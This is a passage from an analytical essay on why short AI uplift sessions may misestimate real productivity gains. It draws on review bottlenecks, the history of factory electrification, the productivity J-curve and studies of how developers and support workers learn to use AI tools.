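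Reviewers under pressure can also keep the queue short by checking less closely. Bartolucci and Vivo work out that when every minute of checking delays the tasks behind it, the best policy is to pass a draft unchecked if its risk of error is below some threshold, which rises as the queue gets busier. In one of their examples, a larger share of risky drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes more doubtful work unchecked just when there is more of it, and the team's output looks fine until the errors surface.

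Errors that come back for repair can lengthen a queue even when AI reduces the average time per task. In another of their examples, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but in 15% of tasks the review misses an error that takes more than two further hours to fix, which brings the average to 51 minutes. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because the occasional long repair delays every task queued behind it. When more than roughly three tasks arrive every four hours, the wait is shorter with AI, because a lower average time helps a nearly overloaded team much more.

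*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code written with AI assistants is harder for other developers to extend later. Developers with AI assistants finished a first programming task in 30.7% less time, comparing medians. Other developers then extended that code without AI. They were an estimated 12.5% faster with code from the AI group, though the 95% credible interval (the range that the statistical model considers 95% likely to hold the true value) included zero and a small slowdown. This result does not support the fear that code written faster with AI takes the next developer longer to extend. But the study covered only one handover of a small program, so it would not show problems that build up over years of changes.

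### Brooks's law

People have to tell each other what they are doing, as well as review each other's work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, is known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. According to *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, the benefit of splitting work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, but the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with N².

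The number of possible links between people grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 links. Five people have 10 possible links, ten have 45 and twenty have 190. A participant working alone has none, so a solo session cannot measure how much time coordination takes.

AI does not add people to a team, so the number of links between members stays the same, but each person may well have more to report over every link if everyone is changing the program three times as fast. But if five people with AI can do what ten did without it, the links fall from 45 to 10, and the team may gain more than any of its members would in a session.

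### What can adjust

John Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), the best-known reply to Amdahl, reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The sequential part of three programs took 0.4–0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021. His figures were higher because his team had made the problem larger to use the extra processors. People who get a more powerful computer use it for finer grids and more detailed simulations, and the sequential part hardly grows. Gustafson therefore measured speed-up against the time the larger problem would have taken on one processor.

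People with AI do much the same when they take on more of the work that AI speeds up. In the earlier example of a day split between programming and correspondence, Amdahl's law gives the uplift on old tasks (1.6), and Gustafson's measure gives the uplift on new tasks (about 3.3).

If people divide their time sensibly, METR's ordering puts the true gain in value between these figures, so Gustafson's reply shows that 1.6 may be too low but not that 3.3 is right. The gap can be very large when people use AI for things they would never have done by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call these Cadillac tasks. One of the two had begun using AI to build personal apps that would once have taken months, and they point out that having built almost none before suggests the apps were not worth much. METR (2026) found the same problem in records of seven of its technical staff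 using Claude Code. Time savings on the tasks they gave it ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

Kwa's formula already accounts for people reallocating their own time, so doing so cannot raise the gain any further when σ is low. At σ = 0, people shift their hours perfectly and the gain is still only 1.5. Within an organisation, shifting hours may also be impossible. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the scarce resource is often a few senior reviewers or specialists, and a junior developer who has saved two hours cannot use them to do a senior colleague's reviews.

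A more promising reply is that AI can speed up reviewing as well. If it cut the average review in the queue example from 60 minutes to 45, ρ would drop from 0.91 to 0.68, and the average wait would fall from 10.1 hours to about 1.6, shorter than before anyone had AI. All the bottleneck arguments weaken as AI gets better at the steps that now hold people up. But in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), humans at the company it studied examine less of the code, and researchers have only begun to evaluate the automated reviewers that replace them.

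Organisations can change their procedures too. A university course note, *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels*, recommends dividing a project into subprojects and giving people specialised roles so that most communication stays within small groups. If ten people split into two groups of five, and one person in each group handles communication with the other group, they need at most 21 links instead of 45. A manager could also drop reviews for low-risk changes or train more reviewers. Organisations can't make these changes during a session but can make them later, so a low delivered gain in the first months after a tool arrives does not show that the gain will stay low.

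### Both errors at once

In the invented practice example, the speed-up was 0.8 in the first session and eventually reached 2 after long practice. Suppose such tasks make up half of a person's work, AI has no effect on the other half, and σ is 0. At first the delivered gain is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/0.8), or 0.89, which is a loss. After practice it is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/2), or 1.33.

The session's 0.8 therefore underestimated the delivered gain. Practice multiplied it by 2.5, to 2, and the half of the work that did not speed up then reduced it by a third, to about 1.33.

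Now suppose the participants had used similar tools before and the session gave 1.5, with everything else the same. Practice now multiplies the gain by only 1.33, and the unchanged work still reduces the result by a third. The delivered gain is again 1.33, so the session's 1.5 was too high. If σ were 2 instead of 0, the two errors would cancel and the delivered gain would be 1.5, exactly as the session estimated. Because the errors have opposite signs, a session can overstate or understate the delivered gain.

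## The case from electricity and computers: large gains come late, after reorganisation

The practice and bottleneck arguments mostly assume that an organisation keeps working the same way. A third argument is that the largest gains from a major technology come from changing how the work is done, which takes years, so a session held before the change cannot detect them. Economists who argue this usually begin with the electric motor, because American factories had used it for more than three decades before their productivity rose sharply.

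### From one big engine to a motor on every machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most factories. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

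In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructed the switch to electricity from the accounts of engineers and managers who took part in it. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, and found two motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced, one driving 1,200 looms and the other 500.

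During the 1890s, some new factories gave each group of related machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Managers could then stop one group while the others ran. The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but Devine concludes that it became the usual form only after the First World War.

With unit drive, machines no longer had to stand in rows. Managers could arrange them in the order materials passed through the factory, and cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that new factories could be single-storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to hold up the shafting.

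Devine's figures for American manufacturing put the spread of motors beside the growth of productivity:

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share rose from under 5% to more than half, yet output per hour grew by only 28%, more slowly than in the twenty years before. In the next ten years it grew by 72%. David and Wright find the same pattern in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together), which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

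### An afternoon's trial in 1895

Suppose the owner of a mill like the one at Taftville had run an uplift session in 1895. The owner would have run a randomly chosen half of the looms from an electric motor for an afternoon and the rest from the steam engine, then compared how much cloth each half produced. The looms would have run at about the same speed either way, and the weavers would have worked as they did the day before. The session speed-up would have been about 1, or slightly more if the motor ran more steadily.

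An owner who measured costs would not have found a much larger gain. Devine reports that group drive typically saved 20–25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was between 0.1% and 0.75% of the total. In a large mill far from cheap water power, steam might even have proved cheaper in the trial, as it had in an engineer's 1891 comparison for plants that used a lot of power.

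A longer trial would have given the same ratio. The motor in the basement did not change the weavers' work, so they had nothing to learn from practice. To find a larger gain, the owner would have needed to test a different use of the motor. In 1901 Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures came from enthusiasts at an engineering meeting, without control groups. But if they were even half right, people who had changed their factories could see a large gain about two decades before it appeared in national statistics.

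A session resembles the trial of the motor in the basement when participants use AI within a procedure designed for people without it. Participants in the Copilot experiment, for instance, wrote the same small program, by the same steps, as they would have without the tool. Researchers could let participants redesign the procedure, but just as nobody in 1895 could have rebuilt a mill in an afternoon, few people could reorganise a software company in eight hours.

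An owner who concluded from the 1895 result that electricity would do little for output over the next ten or fifteen years would still have been roughly right about manufacturing as a whole, but would have been badly wrong to extend that forecast to 1925.

David and Wright argue that factories were slow to change in large part because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. Power from electric utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–17. Toolmakers had to adapt their machines too, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done so for only 30% of their range. Some owners never made the change. A former employee told Devine about a shoe factory in Maine that used electric motors to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

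### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Dedrick and colleagues (2003) reviewed the debate about this puzzle and noted that the first studies, in the 1980s, found no connection between investment in information technology and productivity in firms, industries or the economy.

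The economic historian Paul David suggested an explanation based on electricity. Factories had needed decades to reorganise around the motor, so offices might also need a long time to reorganise around the computer. He and Wright later judged that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far through the American economy as electricity had through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century. On that reading, Solow was looking for the surge about twenty years too early. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, sooner than it would have if computers had followed electricity's timetable exactly.

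Data from individual firms show the same pattern. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared changes in computer use with changes in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed about as much as expected from a normal investment over one year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt took this as a sign that firms were also making slow and costly changes to their organisation, which raised the return on the computers.

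Measurement error may explain part of the difference. If a firm's records of its computers are wrong by a similar amount each year, the error can be as large as the real change over a single year and hide much of that change's effect. Over seven years the real change is larger, so the same error matters less. Estimates for longer periods would then be higher even if the full benefit of computers came immediately. Firms that prosper for other reasons may also buy more computers as they grow.

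Multiplying a session's speed-up by five would be a mistake, because even the study's one-year figures describe whole firms and so are much closer to a delivered gain than to a session speed-up. The study is still relevant to AI assistance because it suggests that even a year, though far longer than an eight-hour session, may be too short for most of the benefit to appear.

### The productivity J-curve

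A firm that is reorganising can look less productive than one that has done nothing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled this problem in *The Productivity J-Curve* for general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, find uses across most of the economy. Firms adopting these technologies must invest in things like new procedures and retraining, which national accounts measure poorly. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it later, when those investments raise output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

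A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work around a new technology while the other 90 make 90 units a year. By the third year the redesign is finished, the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 120 units that year.

| Year | Units made | Redesign work, valued at the units given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
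| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

A statistician who counts only units sees productivity fall by 10% in the first year, stay there in the second and rise by 33% in the third. If the statistician also counts the redesign as output, productivity does not fall, and the later rise is 20%. Under either measure, the firm gives up 20 units that it could have sold in the first two years. The extra 20 units in the third year only make up for that loss, so the firm has no net gain until the fourth year.

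When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for the unmeasured investments that went with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. This difference in the level of productivity had built up over many years.

Because of the J-curve, a longer study can predict the eventual gain less accurately than a short session. Suppose a session at the invented firm had found no speed-up, a ratio of 1. A study that followed the firm for two years would have correctly measured a ratio of 0.9, which is further from the eventual 1.2.

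A second firm could also make 90 units a year for two years and then find that its redesign had failed. It returns to the old procedure and makes 100 units a year from the third year on, with no later gain to make up for the 20 units it lost. Its figures for the first two years are identical to the successful firm's, so an early loss is not evidence that a gain is coming.

### AI in American factories

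The best test so far of the J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau, which asked plant managers in 2021 whether they used AI in tasks such as quality control, maintenance and scheduling. The surveys predate the spread of generative AI, so the results mostly concern systems that inspect products or predict machine failures.

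McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. Among plants that were alike in size, industry, equipment, management and many other respects, those one standard deviation higher on the index, a typical distance between plants, had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. They also used a second dataset to compare about 55,000 firms with the same firms in earlier years. Between 2012 and 2017, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%.

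Their third estimate is far larger. Plants that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that surveys don't record, so the researchers looked for something that would affect a plant's productivity only by affecting whether it used AI. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. With this method, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered productivity by about 44%. (The April 2025 version gave a loss of around 60 percentage points, apparently because it had not converted the result from logarithms into an ordinary percentage.) The estimate applies only to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample whose decision to use AI depended on expertise, and McElheran and colleagues do not treat it as typical. It would also be wrong if managers who lack AI expertise run their plants differently in other ways. The two small losses are more useful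 for judging what happened to an ordinary adopter.

After the dip, firms that had AI in production by 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 grew faster than other firms in employment, sales and output per worker. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker over the four years. This fits the upward part of a J-curve, with two reservations.

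The growth figures exclude firms that closed between 2017 and 2021. If AI put some adopters out of business, the survivors' average makes adoption look better than it was. Faster growth also doesn't establish that the survivors had recovered. A firm that loses 2% and then grows half a percentage point a year faster than its rivals needs about four years to catch up. McElheran and colleagues did not know the exact year each firm adopted AI and could not say when the gains overtook the losses.

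AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, install more industrial robots and employ fewer workers at first, which suggests that the dip was partly real disruption and not just investment that statisticians had failed to count. Older plants lost the most. Many of them gave up established practices, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures, and this could explain roughly half of their loss. In Devine's history, too, new factories adopted unit drive more readily than old ones, because few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked.

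### How far the analogy holds

People remember electricity and computers because they succeeded. A list of technologies that disappointed at first and then transformed the economy leaves out those that started slowly and never succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of technologies that eventually succeed start slowly, as do 95% of those that never succeed. Someone who gave a technology a 50% chance of success before seeing its slow start should then lower that to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49%. With any similar numbers, a slow start hardly changes the odds, so the case for large later gains from AI has to rest on what AI can do and what firms could change.

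Not every successful technology follows this pattern. According to Devine, the earlier switch from water power to steam changed factory design far less than electricity later did. Manufacturers chose steam mostly for its direct cost and because they could use it in more places and seasons. A short session comparing water with steam might have captured most of what mattered.

Electricity may not explain all of the productivity gains of the 1920s either. David and Wright think it was essential but reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and laws passed in the 1920s kept it low. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to general prices than they had been a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use each worker's time better, which electric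 factories allowed them to do.

Britain offers a rough comparison. Its factories electrified faster than American ones after the First World War and had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914 but well below the American surge of more than 5%. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of electricity. It does suggest that gains from the same technology can vary greatly with wages, schooling and management, which uplift sessions don't measure.

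David and Wright also warned against predicting the future of computers from the history of motors. In their view, that history justifies saying it is too early to be disappointed, but it does not show that a surge must come or when it would.

The timing may well differ for AI, because much of the delay with electricity was physical. Electric motors took about a quarter of a century to reach a quarter of factory power, while owners waited for buildings to wear out, toolmakers to redesign their machines and utilities to build power stations. A programmer who wants an AI assistant needs only a subscription. By February 2026, less than four years after Copilot's general release, METR was having trouble finding developers who would agree to work without AI.

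Factories have been slower to adopt the older kinds of AI. In a survey of about 28,500 plants, only 22.8% reported any use of AI in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*). When asked that year what had prevented or delayed its use, about 43% of managers named cost, 28% the difficulty of finding a use for it in their business, and 12% a lack of expertise. Generative AI is probably easing the cost problem, since a chatbot costs far less than a machine-vision system, but cheaper tools do not solve the problem of finding a use, which is one of reorganisation.

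Fast adoption is also weak evidence that the large gains will come soon. Motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, but the productivity surge had barely begun because most factories had not yet reorganised their work around them. For AI, a better indicator than adoption would be the share of firms that have changed who does what, which steps they require and what they check. Some software companies are already making such changes, including the one mentioned earlier where people now review less of the code. Changing a review policy takes weeks, whereas rebuilding a factory takes years, so software companies could plausibly go through the whole J-curve in a few years. Old manufacturers, hospitals and government departments have more procedures to change, some of which exist for legal or safety reasons. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and causes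 friction particularly in established firms.

Motors also stayed much the same while factories adapted to them, but AI models change every few months. A firm that spends two years redesigning its work around one model's weaknesses may find that a newer model no longer has them. That could waste part of the investment or make the redesign unnecessary. Unlike motors, AI might also do some of the reorganising, by rewriting old software or drafting new procedures.

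Gains from reorganisation matter more the further ahead someone is looking. If reorganisation takes five years, a company deciding whether to release a model that it will replace within a year can mostly ignore these gains, because they will come with later models. A forecast for the 2030s has to include them, even though no session run today can measure them.

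## Do people get better with AI tools over weeks and months?

A company may need years to rearrange its work around a new technology, but one person can learn a new tool in weeks or months, so the practice argument is easier to test. Researchers have followed programmers, customer-support staff and chatbot users for long enough to compare people with more and less experience of AI. Experienced users often benefit more from it, but it is much harder to say how much of the difference comes from learning.

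### Programmers working on their own projects

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. Its 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, split into pieces of at most about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided by a simulated coin toss whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could also choose not to use AI.

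*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). This is equivalent to a session speed-up of 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. Unlike most uplift sessions, the trial also counted the time developers spent on corrections after a colleague had reviewed their work. Corrections averaged 15 minutes per task with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance, so they explain at most part of the slowdown.

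The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before the trial, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. On these averages, a developer would have believed that a task that takes an hour without AI took 48 minutes with it, when it took 71. Economists and machine-learning experts surveyed by METR were even less accurate, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. Bad timekeeping doesn't explain the gap, because on tasks with screen recordings, the length of the recordings showed a 25% slowdown and the developers' own records showed 24%.

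This gap affects learning as well as measurement. Developers who knew exactly when AI helped would have lost no time by having it available, because they could have left it off whenever it didn't. To learn that, they would have had to notice when it was slowing them down. In Crossman's account of practice, people keep whichever method has been fastest so far, which assumes they can tell which one that is. Speed may not have been the developers' only aim, though. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% went on using Cursor after the trial.

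### Whether inexperience explains the slowdown

Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison suggested that the trial mainly showed how much there is to learn, and that developers slow down while they are learning to use AI and fit it into their existing habits. He pointed out that a quarter of the participants got faster, and that one of the top performers had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience.

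Becker and colleagues checked in several ways whether developers improved with practice. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The slowdown also stayed about the same when the researchers left out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks, though the average developer did only 8.5, so leaving out eight leaves little to measure. Finally, they found no clear improvement over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor.

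Only one developer in METR's trial was recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks changes the estimate for the most experienced group from a 25% speed-up to roughly zero. That is still better than a 19% slowdown, so the correction does not refute Willison, but two developers with such different results are very weak evidence of a learning curve.

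The flat result over the first 50 hours deserves more weight, though not a lot. On the hypothetical power curve from earlier, a person's speed-up would have risen from 0.8 to about 1.45 in that time. METR saw nothing like this, but it would have struggled to detect a smaller improvement. The confidence interval for the main result, based on 246 tasks, is 37 percentage points wide. The interval for a group with a quarter of the tasks would be roughly twice as wide, so a moderate gain from practice could easily go undetected.

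Other explanations for the slowdown don't involve inexperience. The developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay. More practice with Cursor would not have given the model that knowledge, although it might have taught the developers when not to use it. Becker and colleagues left open whether people with much more experience would benefit.

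### The same experiment with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

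The change from 19% more time to 18% less may not reflect practice alone, because the first figure comes from all 16 original developers, six of whom are missing from the second, and the tools had changed in between. The newcomers' smaller gain doesn't show how much the returning developers had learned either, because METR recruited the newcomers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The intervals for the returning developers' and newcomers' gains also both include no effect.

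METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, mainly because some developers refused to take part and others withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and that AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. With AI, all ten take 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves the three that AI helps with most out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%, even if METR randomises the other seven carefully.

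Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks were easier than the full set assigned, which again makes AI's benefit look smaller. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Other problems could have pushed the estimate either way. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some also said they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suit AI, so the measured gain may be larger than it would be on their old work. METR's view that the true effect is higher is therefore a judgement about which of these biases is largest. That judgement seems reasonable, given how many developers admitted to withholding tasks.

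We can only guess how much higher the true speed-up is. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found a 6% speed-up for the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure and did not offer it as a best guess. But even 20% could be too low if people withheld tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, because nothing in the data resembles those tasks.

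### Customer support, where the gain came quickly and stayed level

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a simpler tool and followed many more people. Its data covered 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. An AI tool monitored each conversation and suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. The company gave workers access at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate the tool's effect.

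With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour. Most of this gain appeared in the first month of use. The gain grew slightly in the second month, then stayed level until the data ended, about five months after workers got access. A one-month study would have come close to the five-month result. An afternoon's session might not have, because workers may have done worse on their first day than in the rest of the month, and monthly figures cannot show whether they did. The workers also had three hours of training before they started.

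Workers kept changing how they used the tool after their output had levelled off. At first, those with more than a year in the job followed 30% of its suggestions, while those with less than three months followed 37%. Both groups followed more over time, and the gap closed within five months. Following more suggestions did not visibly raise average output, and it may have been a mistake for the most skilled workers, since the tool slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

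The software occasionally failed, leaving workers without suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, workers who had used the tool for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month were barely faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that workers had learned lasting skills from the tool. The outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

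Learning from the tool's advice is different from learning to use the tool, and it would make a later session misleading. Suppose a worker takes 40 minutes to handle a chat before getting the tool and 35 minutes with it. After three months, the worker has absorbed its advice and takes 35 minutes with or without it. An experimenter who then switched the tool on and off would measure a speed-up of 1 (no effect), although the tool had caused the whole improvement.

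Managers decided who got access first, so they may have favoured workers who were likely to do well. The researchers checked for this in two ways. First, they looked at a small pilot in which the company had given access to about half of some 50 workers, chosen at random. The 22 pilot users they could identify gained about as much as everyone else, but the records did not show who had been in the control group, so the researchers compared them with other colleagues. Second, they reran the main analysis using the date when the first person in each worker's team got access, which depended less on that worker's own performance. This raised the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.55 extra resolutions per hour.

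It was also possible to check the effect of better software, because people who started later got a more recent version. In their first month, they gained about as much as the early starters had in theirs.

However, the company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. Workers read its suggestions and decided whether to send them, which leaves much less to learn than delegating a programming task to an agent. The result may also not carry over to other companies, even in customer support. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, AI assistance improved conversations with customers but didn't resolve more of their problems, and it disrupted the work of the best performers.

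### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

The largest gain over time comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Hao He and colleagues followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The company did not limit how much they could use AI coding tools. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

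The researchers also used difference-in-differences to estimate AI's share of this increase, counting from the month each developer first used an AI tool. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and it kept rising as they used it more. In the researchers' preferred model, a developer who used AI as much as was typical in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as before. The researchers suggest that studies of AI coding tools disagree partly because short ones capture only the initial jump.

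The timing of the later growth makes it doubtful that practice explains it. Output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after a developer's first use, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. These figures allow for the company's order but not for other changes that affected everyone in a given month. People usually improve quickly at first with practice and then more slowly, but here output grew by less than 3% between the third and sixth months and by 28% between the sixth and ninth. If practice does explain the later growth, this is the strongest evidence yet that short sessions understate what AI does for people.

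For someone who began in July 2025, the ninth month was April 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers considered large advances, and the company's spending on AI was climbing steeply. Developers may have found a better way to work around then, but better models would have produced the same pattern.

The formula behind the 1.46 does not settle this either. It assumes that output rises by the same percentage each time a developer's running total of AI-written lines doubles, about 1.7% in the preferred model. The published coefficients imply that a typical total in April 2026 was very roughly 50,000 lines. Under the formula, the first 1,000 of those lines bring nearly two-thirds of the gain from accumulated use. Much of the gain that the researchers attribute to accumulated use could therefore arrive within weeks of starting, much sooner than the nine-month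 figures suggest.

The researchers are cautious about this part of their estimate because developers who produce more for any reason also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may cause heavy use as well as the reverse. They tried to measure the effect of each new model separately and got implausible results. Output appeared to fall by 12% after Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 19% after Opus 4.5, then rise by 85% after Opus 4.6. They also tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, and found a fall of 21%. They concluded that they could not separate the models' effects from other changes at the company.

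Subtracting the change among non-users doesn't remove the effect of better models, because a better model raises output only for people who use it. Also, of the 113 developers who never adopted AI according to the usage records, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting them as non-users would make the estimated gain too small.

The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. Two standard methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that these methods treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as unrelated to AI, and so understate an effect that increases with use. They may be right, but with estimates ranging from 14% to 46%, only the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

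Changes in code review make it harder to attribute the rise to individual skill. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39% of pull requests before the order, but only 21% by the end. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half.

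By April 2026 people were therefore checking a smaller share of developers' work than in early 2025, which may have let some developers produce more pull requests without getting better at using AI. But review did not become faster in every case. After the order, AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from start to finish than comparable ones. The researchers deliberately count the changes in review as part of AI's total effect. That makes sense for a company that wants to know what it gained, but it combines the effects of practice with those of reorganisation.

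Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about level, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. These coarse measures would miss code that is merely harder to maintain. The researchers also checked whether people were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

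Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large projects that were about ten years old on average. The kind of project may therefore explain more of the disagreement between the two studies than the developers' experience does.

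### New and long-standing users in the same week

Anthropic (2026) avoided the problem of changing models by comparing newer and longer-standing users over the same period. Its March 2026 *Economic Index* report covers conversations with Claude from 5 to 12 February. Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else.

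Some of this difference arose because experienced users ask for different things. When Anthropic compared people making the same narrow kind of request, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for users' choice of model, their country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Everyone in the sample had access to the same week's models, so model improvements over time cannot explain the gap.

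But the long-standing users are a selected group, because they chose to sign up early and then kept using Claude. Suppose 100 new users never improve. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. After six months, 40 of the more successful half are still using Claude, but only 20 of the other half. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average among those who remain is 73.3%. That is 3.3 points higher than the average for new users, about the same gap Anthropic found, even though nobody improved.

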